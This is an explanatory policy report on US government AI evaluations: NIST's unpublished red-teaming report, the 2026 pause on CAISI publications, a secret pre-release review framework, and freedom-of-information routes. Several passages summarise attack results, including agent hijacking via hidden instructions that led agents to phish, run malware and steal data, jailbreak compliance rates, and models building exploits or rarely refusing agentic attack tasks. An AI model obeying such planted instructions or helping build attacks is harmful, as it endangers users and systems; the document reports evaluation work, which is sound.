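The evidence about the motive is weaker because the public doesn't know the sources' names or jobs. A NIST manager could have seen the decision being made, but a volunteer who spent two days attacking chatbots probably couldn't have. At least some of the people involved seem to have been guessing. One participant suspected hostility to diversity, equity and inclusion, and another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. The agencies' silence adds very little because press offices often decline to comment, although the agencies could easily have said so if the report had simply failed technical review.

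According to The Decoder, a former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. If that's true, the report might have stalled no matter who won the election. But it also suggests that political caution was already common at NIST, which makes it easier to believe that nervous officials would shelve a report in January 2025.

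The sources reportedly described officials trying to avoid a future conflict, so the phrase "political pressure" in The Decoder's headline overstates what they said. The Decoder's account mentions no request from Trump's team. Biden's appointees ran the Commerce Department until 20 January, so if the decision came before then, either they or career staff made it. Trump's appointees then had more than six months before WIRED's story to release the report but did not do so.

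In July 2025 the new administration published its AI Action Plan, which called for the same kind of red-teaming that the unpublished report described. The plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework. Participants in the red-teaming exercise had used a guide from that framework and tested for disinformation, among other things. An official who worried in January about the new government's reaction would therefore have had reason to worry about the report's terms, but not about the red-teaming itself. An editor could have kept the attacks in the published report and left out the disputed categories.

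The explanation may be less political. The report may have contained attacks that still worked, or the product owners may have objected. But Kennedy and colleagues presented findings from the exercise at a CAMLIS workshop in 2025, so no one had blocked all discussion of it. Their short paper doesn't list the attacks or name the four owners. It attributes the CAMLIS round to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner", but names NIST as a partner in the online round. Some part of the government probably still didn't want its name on the exercise a year later, even though NIST had advertised the programme as open.

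The report was most likely withheld because of an anticipated clash with the new administration. That explanation fits the timing and the reported accounts, and the alternatives would better explain cutting parts of the report than withholding all of it. There is much less reason to think that Trump's team ordered it suppressed.

### Suppression or caution?

Officials have good reasons for holding documents back during a change of government. A new secretary will want to see what the department is about to publish, and outgoing officials may not want to commit their successors to something in the final week. These holds should apply regardless of a document's findings and end once the new leadership has had time to read it. Withholding becomes suppression when officials choose which reports to hold because the findings are politically awkward, or keep a finished report back indefinitely for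 that reason.

The length of the delay is evidence against NIST, because no handover takes more than six months. It is less clear whether officials singled out awkward reports. WIRED's claim that NIST held back several AI documents is consistent with either a general pause or a decision to withhold everything on a few unwelcome subjects.

If WIRED's sources are right about the motive, the decision broke NIST's own integrity rule, whichever president's officials made it. NIST might reply that the report assessed the agency's own guidance, so it was partly about policy. Under the 2008 order, that could justify treating the report as an official communication and considering its political effects. The defence would be weaker under the integrity rule, which protects scientific findings in any kind of document.

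NIST's records could settle most of this. The agency prints the date of the review board's approval in its technical reports. *NIST Scientific Integrity Program* (Andrews and Zwolak, 2024), for example, was approved on 20 March 2024. If the tracking system has an approval date for the CAMLIS report, the report was stopped after scientific review, and a political motive becomes much more likely. If the report never reached the board, an author or manager dropped it earlier, perhaps for an ordinary reason such as a contract running out. It would also help to know whether the supervisor classed the report as research or an official statement, whether there was a written refusal, and what publication terms were agreed with Humane Intelligence and the four owners.

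The most informative record would be a list of every NIST document awaiting clearance on 20 January 2025, with the date each one came out. If papers on concrete and atomic clocks appeared on schedule while those on AI bias and disinformation never appeared, a general transition pause couldn't explain the difference. NIST's integrity officer must also publish yearly counts of inquiries and appeals, and leadership isn't allowed to change their substance, but a count of zero would prove little because staff may have been afraid to complain. Officials' emails about the decision would be better evidence of their motives, though freedom-of-information law may exempt them from release as internal deliberations.

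## Why did the US testing centre stop publishing evaluations in June 2026?

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order. No official has explained the decision on the record. The pause was shorter and narrower than most accounts suggest. NIST released another CAISI evaluation on 17 July and two more by mid-September, all three of Chinese models. NIST's site shows no report devoted to an American model either since the pause or in the eighteen months before it.

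### What CAISI published before the pause

CAISI's best-known report, published on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones, including models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Opus 4. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the American models did better on nearly all of the 19 benchmarks, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. NIST's official summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, also says that DeepSeek lagged in cost, security and adoption.

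The security results were the most striking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent work for the attacker. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than the American models to follow such instructions. Hijacked agents simulated phishing, running malware and stealing data. CAISI also tried jailbreaking, or wording a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

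Two other findings depend more on what CAISI chose to measure. DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones, and one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Different political questions or a different American model could have changed those numbers considerably, but changes in what CAISI measured would be much less likely to eliminate the gap of 94% to 8%.

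On 1 May 2026 CAISI published a second DeepSeek report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (NIST, 2026). It put the model about eight months behind the frontier, meaning roughly that a leading American model had reached the same overall level eight months earlier.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how CAISI makes such comparisons. CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's skill and each task's difficulty together, based on which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance.

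The same report lists scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro that show why a government's own tests are useful. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 43.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Leaked answers may partly explain the smaller gap on the public test. Another probable reason is that its questions have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

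### Did CAISI publish more than 40 evaluations?

Many accounts of the pause mention that CAISI had completed, though not necessarily published, more than 40 evaluations. The count comes from CAISI's May 2026 announcement of new testing agreements, and AI Law Wiki (2026) words it as evaluations that the centre "has completed". Some accounts wrongly treat them all as public. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, describes a "public track record of more than forty evaluations" that gave everyone a shared baseline.

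CAISI had published about five evaluations by then. Two were the joint reports with UK AISI in late 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The others were the two DeepSeek reports and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, on a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in November 2025. CAISI had therefore kept roughly seven out of eight evaluations private before anyone told it to stop publishing. Most of the private ones were presumably tests of American models, done under agreements with their developers.

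CAISI had never built a public record of how American frontier models perform. The pause made such a record less likely, at a time when the centre was gaining access to more of those models.

### From the May agreements to the June instruction

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki, so some results were never likely to become public.

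The announcement is now missing from the list of CAISI news on NIST's website, where it should appear just after the DeepSeek V4 Pro report. An official may have removed it, but the list also omits the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, which has its own page on the site, so the omission could be an accident of how NIST compiles the list.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. A week later, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the order. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

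ONCD has no formal authority over CAISI, which is a Commerce Department centre. CAISI may have complied because Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross to co-manage it about two months earlier. The Journal relied on unnamed sources. The public doesn't know how the instruction was worded, whether it covered foreign models or when it was supposed to end.

### What section 3 of the order requires

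Section 3 of the order is the only public text that might justify the pause. Trump gave three officials 60 days to carry it out: the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). They had to consult several others, including the commerce secretary (acting through NIST's director), but the order does not mention CAISI.

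The agencies' first task was to create "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", one whose cyber capabilities are advanced enough to justify special handling. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but nothing requires them to make the assessments public.

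The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, in consultation with other officials. In a letter dated 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, told Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that he took this to mean the director decides when sharing is appropriate (Budd (2026)). The more natural reading is that the director decides which models are covered, since the passage uses "determine" only for the threshold. On that reading, the order doesn't settle who controls sharing.

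The second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether its model is covered and, if so, give officials access for up to 30 days. Under the order, that period ends when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which may be earlier than the public release that news reports usually give as the endpoint. The confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements that come with access are the best basis in the order's text for withholding a report, though they apply only to covered models that a developer has submitted.

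Section 3 doesn't require CAISI to stop publishing. The classified process concerns cyber skills, so it gives no reason to hold back a report on hijacking, political bias or mathematics. Trump also stated in section 5 that the order doesn't impair the legal authority of any department, which would include NIST's authority to publish research.

A short pause could still be reasonable. If the NSA sets a secret threshold for dangerous hacking skill while CAISI publishes detailed hacking scores for the same models, a reader who learns which models the government has designated could work out the threshold roughly. Officials might sensibly want to decide what is secret before they publish anything more. This would justify delaying cyber results by weeks, but not halting all publication indefinitely.

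The order also moved the lead on cyber testing from CAISI towards agencies with their own problems, including CISA. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials.

### What CAISI published after the pause

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, and NIST published it on 17 July, after nine days of clearance (*CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). The full report gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day of release.

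| Published | Model tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
| After tests in November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the frontier |
| *9 June 2026* | *The Journal reports the pause* | |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
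| 23 July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, well below the best American models |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Most cyber-capable open-weight model |

The GLM-5.2 report contains a surprising amount about American models. One of its tests is ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, a configuration the public can't use.

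CAISI also reported on GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in ten tasks where it worked as an agent to build an attack. CAISI described the types of cyber request, but for its biology test it disclosed only that the questions were private and sensitive, and that GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did. CAISI thus appears to leave out much the same things as UK AISI.

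Six days later, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report on Moonshot's model, a week after the model's launch and before the planned release of its weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The report's written findings mostly refer to American models as a group, without naming them. This may reflect new caution, or only that the report was short, preliminary and written with a partner.

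In September CAISI assessed GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cite CAISI's findings in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, alongside their own tests, in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, so readers have good reason to want a government assessment as well.

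CAISI published three evaluations in the eight months before the pause and three more in the two months from mid-July. The pause left no visible gap in the public record, and it may not have delayed any reports on Chinese models.

### Which explanation fits best?

According to Gizmodo, the Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models, including Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. In the only quoted White House response, spokeswoman Liz Huston called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" but gave no reason for the halt.

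The security concern is probably sincere, but it doesn't explain well why the ban covered all reports, even headline scores. Within six weeks, NIST had published Mythos Preview's score on a test of building cyberattacks, which it probably wouldn't have done if officials had thought such scores were dangerous.

Rivalry between offices may also have mattered. The Journal described the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Cairncross, and reported that some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Agencies that are about to take over a subject have an interest in stopping a small office elsewhere from publishing its own evaluations in the meantime.

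The most likely explanation combines the two. White House officials probably wanted to control what the government said about dangerous models while they set up the new process, and stopped all the reports because that was simpler than sorting them one by one. They probably then allowed reports on Chinese open-weight models, perhaps because these supported the administration's message about American leadership. An instruction that never covered foreign models would fit the public record equally well.

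Whether the pause broke NIST's ban on political suppression depends on the motive. A short hold on every report for security reasons would probably be acceptable. A lasting practice of publishing unflattering results about Chinese companies while withholding those about American ones would be harder to defend.

### The framework that the public can't read

The administration met its 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework but did not publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through a draft on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini could not establish whether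 the framework was kept secret for national security, to avoid comments from outside experts or for some other reason.

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people who described the document to Axios for *Scoop*, a story on the framework:

- A covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions.
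- Open models are excluded, and nothing in the framework restricts them once they are released.
- During the 30-day review, few employees may use the model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who has had access.
- Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. It was unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether they could include foreign governments.

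Two of these terms affect publication. If no single office runs the review, none is responsible for reporting its results, and any participant may be able to block a report. The framework also excludes open-weight models, and these are the models CAISI has reported on since July, with closed American models appearing only for comparison. This pattern is consistent with a policy of publishing evaluations only of models outside the framework, though the administration has never announced one.

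Meanwhile the government has acted on closed models without any public CAISI report. Forlini writes that in June it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by putting them under export controls, then worked with the company on their security before allowing them back. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. NIST's list includes no evaluation devoted to any of these models.

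### Who objected, and to what?

Budd's letter is the clearest objection to the pause itself. The senator supported the order's aim of protecting critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise, but argued that open findings help the whole research community and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". Budd asked only that the White House let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Four days later, Budd's office gave the request a firmer title, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

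NIST published the GLM-5.2 report about three weeks after the letter. The timing doesn't show that the letter worked, but the administration could easily accept Budd's argument because it concerned Chinese models. The same argument would do much less to persuade officials to publish an awkward finding about an American company.

Other members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. By then, two reports had appeared since the pause. The members may have overlooked them or may have meant reports on American models.

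OpenAI called for strengthening CAISI in the week before the Journal's story, so the call can't have been a response to the pause, although OpenAI is often listed among the critics. OpenAI had its own reasons to want a well-funded technical partner in government, and it could want one even if the results stayed private.

In September a broader group of more than two dozen organisations sent a letter asking the White House to release the secret framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. The signers ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and Free Press on the left. They argued that the government has a duty to explain how it reviews models, and that secrecy favours the largest companies,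 which have seen the rules, over open-source developers, which mostly haven't. They also wanted Congress to be informed. Earlier that month, the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for the document.

### CAISI in November and December 2026

CAISI has had no permanent director since Chris Fall resigned in July. In April, the administration dropped an earlier candidate for the job, a former Anthropic researcher, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Fall had been director for about two months when the pause began, but SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* gives no sign that Fall left because of it.

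NIST's director, Arvind Raman, is filling in as director of CAISI, which removes a possible check on publication. The head of an agency or a delegate approves its official documents, so Raman can now both propose a CAISI report and approve it. A permanent CAISI director might have argued for publishing a report that NIST's leadership found inconvenient.

The centre's informal reporting to a White House office is harder to scrutinise than a formal transfer would be, because it may leave no document showing who approved or stopped a report. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre and instead pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from a council of science advisers. In September Trump had asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration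 has not explained how it will check whether they comply.

The Associated Press also reported in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". This was not true of the whole period since June, though CAISI had released no model evaluation in the seven weeks before the story appeared. It has since put out guidance. On 24 November it asked for comments, due by 22 February 2027, on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on how to measure the extra ability a person gains from using an AI model. NIST also lists a recent guide to handling incidents during AI training and testing.

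Both documents are about methods and contain no verdict on a particular company's model. As of early December, CAISI's latest published evaluation is still the GLM-5.3 report of 17 September. A gap of eleven weeks isn't unusual for the centre, which probably went longer between its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

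## What can freedom-of-information law bring out?

People can use freedom-of-information law to request documents that CAISI or UK AISI hasn't published. The United States has had a Freedom of Information Act since 1966 and Britain since 2000, and both acts give people a right to government records unless an exemption applies. An AI evaluation can fall under several exemptions at once, so the acts are more useful for finding out how a government tests models than how the models performed.

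### How a request works

In the United States, a requester writes to the agency that holds the records and describes them. The agency has 20 working days to respond. If the requester can show an urgent need to inform the public, the agency should move the request up the queue, and it has ten calendar days to decide whether to do so. The agency must release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Since 2016, it has been allowed to withhold a record only if it foresees some harm from release or another law forbids release.

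A requester who loses an appeal to the agency can sue in federal court. If the agency ignores the request, the requester can usually sue without appealing. Once sued, the agency normally has to provide a Vaughn index, which lists each withheld record with the reason for withholding it. The judge can also read the records in private.

British departments also have 20 working days to respond, or longer if they need to weigh the public interest. They can refuse a request if finding the records would take more than 24 hours of staff time. A dissatisfied requester can ask the department to review its decision, then complain to the information regulator, and finally appeal to a tribunal. Requests about UK AISI should go to its new parent department, the Cabinet Office.

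### Which exemptions does an AI evaluation meet?

| Reason for withholding | United States | Britain | Public-interest test in Britain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Exemption 1, classified information | Section 24 | Yes |
| Material from or about the security agencies | No separate exemption | Section 23 | No |
| Another law forbids release | Exemption 3 | Section 44 | No |
| Business secrets | Exemption 4 | Section 43, commercial interests | Yes |
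| Information given in confidence | Mostly Exemption 4 | Section 41 | Not in the act itself |
| Internal advice and policy-making | Exemption 5 | Sections 35 and 36 | Yes |

#### The American exemptions

The exemption for classified information applies only if officials have classified the material properly, and they may not classify something just to avoid embarrassment. Judges rarely question an agency's judgment about what would harm national security. A log of a model helping to design a weapon would almost certainly qualify for the exemption, while a description of how agencies divide testing among themselves usually shouldn't.

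Congress has also passed many statutes that protect particular kinds of information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, for example, protects details of threats and defences that companies share with the government under its terms. Another protects some of the data that comes from federal research agreements.

The exemption for confidential commercial information became much broader in 2019, when the Supreme Court decided *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked for data on how much individual shops took in food stamps each year. Under the test that most courts had used since 1974, such information was confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get similar information in the future. The court rejected the harm requirement. Commercial information now counts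 as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The justices left open whether the assurance is necessary.

If a developer lends CAISI an unreleased model and a description of its safeguards under a confidentiality agreement, both conditions for exemption hold, and the developer needn't show that a rival would gain anything from the description. An agency can therefore do much to make information exempt by promising to keep it private.

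A requester might still argue that the exemption doesn't cover a score CAISI produced with its own tests, because it covers only information that comes from someone outside the government. The developer could reply that the score reveals something about its private model. Developers also publish many safety results themselves, which makes it harder to argue that they customarily keep such results private. Some courts have read the 2016 rule on foreseeable harm as restoring part of the old test, but they disagree about how much.

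The exemption for internal deliberation protects drafts and advice so that officials can argue candidly before they decide. It doesn't normally protect final policies or plain facts. Emails debating whether to release the unpublished NIST report on the CAMLIS exercise would probably be exempt, but the date on which NIST's review board approved the report, if it ever did, probably wouldn't be.

#### The British exemptions

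The main difference between the two countries' laws is the public-interest test. Even if a British exemption for national security, policy-making or commercial interests applies, the department must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. None of the four American exemptions has such a test. A British requester can therefore argue that voters need to know about a dangerous model, but that argument carries little legal weight in an American case about classified or commercial information.

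The public interest test doesn't apply to material from or about the security agencies. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helps UK AISI with its cyber tests, is part of GCHQ, one of those agencies. Anything the centre contributed to a cyber test probably can't be obtained through a freedom-of-information request.

The public-interest test also doesn't apply to information given in confidence, although the ordinary law of confidence has a public-interest defence that partly serves the same purpose. However, this exemption covers only information a department obtained from someone else. In 2006 a tribunal ruled, in a case about a request for Derry City Council's agreement with the airline Ryanair, that a contract isn't generally information that one side gave the other. By that reasoning, UK AISI's access agreements with developers mostly fall outside the exemption. The government would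 have to rely on the exemption for commercial interests instead and weigh the public interest, so the agreements look like they are among the more promising things to request.

Test scores are harder to classify. The policy-making exemption might cover them until ministers make a decision, but statistics that informed the decision lose that protection afterwards. Another exemption covers unfinished research that a department plans to publish, if early release would harm the research or the people involved. That exemption would fit an ongoing evaluation much better than one the institute finished a year ago and never wrote up.

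### Protect Democracy's request for the framework

The best American example is a request for the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models before release. Protect Democracy, which campaigns against authoritarianism, sent it on 7 August 2026 to ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the companies involved and the legal authority for it. It also seeks the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that began in July.

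Protect Democracy had asked only for the rules, leaving out the material that would be hardest to obtain. Its *Complaint* (2026), which opened the later lawsuit, states that it wasn't seeking the classified benchmarks or the thresholds at which a model becomes "covered". It had good reason to think the rules were unclassified. According to the complaint, an unnamed White House official had told reporters on 3 August that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Next Web also reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not.

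The agencies' first replies were discouraging. El-Mallawany (2026), one of the organisation's lawyers, lists them by date in a sworn statement, *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*. On 17 August ONCD wrote that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The science office wrote the same day that it couldn't accept a request sent as an attachment, so El-Mallawany pasted the text into an email and sent it again on 25 August. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security hadn't acknowledged the request by the end of the month.

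Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. It asked for an early order because new models were going through the review every few weeks and Congress would soon have to decide whether to renew the 2015 cybersecurity act. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) proposed that the agencies finish searching by 15 September and, by 30 September, either release the records or justify withholding them.

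The science office responded quickly to the lawsuit, producing 132 pages in mid-September, but it had redacted nearly all of them. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reported learning little except that Michael Kratsios, who heads the office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint report that the two sides filed on 15 September. It still wanted the framework's text, the legal authority and the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies had received. It now asked for documents identifying the "trusted partners" (the organisations that may use a covered model before its general release) rather than every participating company.

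ONCD replied for all four agencies on Friday 30 October and refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal on 2 November and noted that it came despite the September agreement. The refusal may not have broken that agreement, because an agency that agrees to process records by a certain date doesn't usually give up its right to claim exemptions.

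### What did ONCD withhold, and on what grounds?

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, reports the contents of ONCD's letter and index. The government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages, and ONCD wrote that it couldn't reasonably separate out any part for release. Reed's *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (2026) gives the same totals.

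| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | Classified information; another statute; internal deliberation |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal deliberation |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | Classified information; another statute; commercial information |

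The claim that the framework is classified seems to conflict with what officials told reporters in August. Those officials may have been wrong, or the text may mention a classified threshold. The framework may also have been classified later, since President Barack Obama's 2009 order on classification allows this even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official directs it. ONCD wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That would be surprising, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all already given feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

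The other statute ONCD cited, the 2015 cybersecurity act, protects information such as the details of a software flaw or a way to block an attack. Neither rules for submitting a model to the government nor a list of trusted partners looks much like these examples.

Internal deliberation is also a weak ground for withholding a finished policy. A White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline", though defenders of the secrecy have described it as still evolving. ONCD's letter also cited the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents as well as drafts. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request for the framework, argued in August that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the order have no executive privilege (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*,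 2026). The privilege generally belongs to the president and close White House advisers, so whether it applies may depend on who wrote the framework and for whom.

ONCD has a better case for withholding the trusted partners' names. It explained that the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. Businesses usually keep such lists private, so the lists fit the Argus Leader test well. The public arguably has a stronger interest in these names than in most customer lists, because the government was helping to decide who got powerful models first, but the exemption doesn't take that interest into account.

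Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November, and news outlets had reported none by early December. A judge could well order the government to release at least part of the framework, but the messages about trusted partners will probably stay private.

Even so, the refusal was informative. The index gives the framework's title, length and date. It also indicates that the government was naming trusted partners to AI companies by 25 June, more than a month before the framework was finished. That fits with OpenAI's agreement in late June to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted. ONCD listed no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms, and the only document it offered on legal authority was a draft of the order the president later signed. Either the agencies never put the terms and legal authority in writing, or they didn't search thoroughly.

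### Requests in Britain

The public British examples are much less dramatic. On 20 September 2024, the day after UK AISI announced a conference in San Francisco, someone asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then its parent department, about the guests, the budget and the use of public money. DSIT released part of the information within a week, according to its *FOI2024-00412* (2024). That month it also answered a request for the cost of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, according to DSIT's *FOI2024-00383* (2024).

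DSIT has been less helpful with broad requests. One person asked for staff emails and Teams messages that linked to a *New Scientist* article about the technology secretary's use of ChatGPT, along with other messages from the same chats. DSIT confirmed that it held the information but refused the request as too burdensome. The magazine had got its story through a much narrower request for the minister's ChatGPT records, some of which DSIT released.

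None of these requests concerned a developer agreement or a test result, and no such request to UK AISI is publicly known. Some may exist, since departments don't publish every response. The Cabinet Office couldn't refuse a request just by relying on a general statement like UK AISI's, that its results "often contain sensitive material". It would have to show that an exemption covered the particular record and, for most exemptions, that the public interest favoured withholding it.

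### What is within reach?

Requesters will probably do best asking for facts about the testing process. A list of CAISI's completed evaluations, with start, end and approval dates, would contain no test questions and very little advice. An agency could black out the names of unreleased models and release the rest. Requesters can also reasonably ask for publication policies, spending figures and the standard terms of access agreements, although ONCD's refusal shows that even a policy can take a lawsuit to obtain.

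Test results are much less likely to come out. A requester might obtain a headline score with no security value for a model already on sale, particularly in Britain, where requesters can argue that disclosure is in the public interest. Scores for unreleased models and detailed results on weapons or hacking will probably stay private. In both countries officials can sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists, which would let them keep secret whether they had tested a particular model.

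Freedom-of-information requests are very unlikely to bring out test questions or working attacks, and agencies have good reasons to withhold them. Anything released to one requester is in effect released to everyone, so an agency can't give a jailbreak to a trustworthy academic under this law without also making it available to criminals.

The order to pause CAISI's reports in June 2026 should be easier to get than any of this technical material. It was a decision, so the exemption for deliberation shouldn't cover it, and it presumably contained no test data. But freedom-of-information law covers only records, so if White House officials gave the instruction over the phone, there may be nothing to release.

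## What do government testers owe the developers who give them access?

Government testers have to keep a developer's secrets, and in practice they also tell the developer what they found. It is much less clear whether a developer can edit or block a government report, because the detailed terms of access aren't public in either Britain or the United States.

### The American agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. It planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. The announcement doesn't mention who may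 publish the results.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. Most memoranda of understanding aren't, but even a statement of general aims can contain a binding confidentiality clause or come with a separate confidentiality agreement. A company giving testers access to its most valuable unreleased product would presumably have insisted on one or the other.

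Both agreements have since changed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model in August 2025, mentions a newly signed, updated agreement with CAISI. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described the earlier partnerships as "renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships were now based on "updated MOUs". NIST didn't explain which terms had changed.

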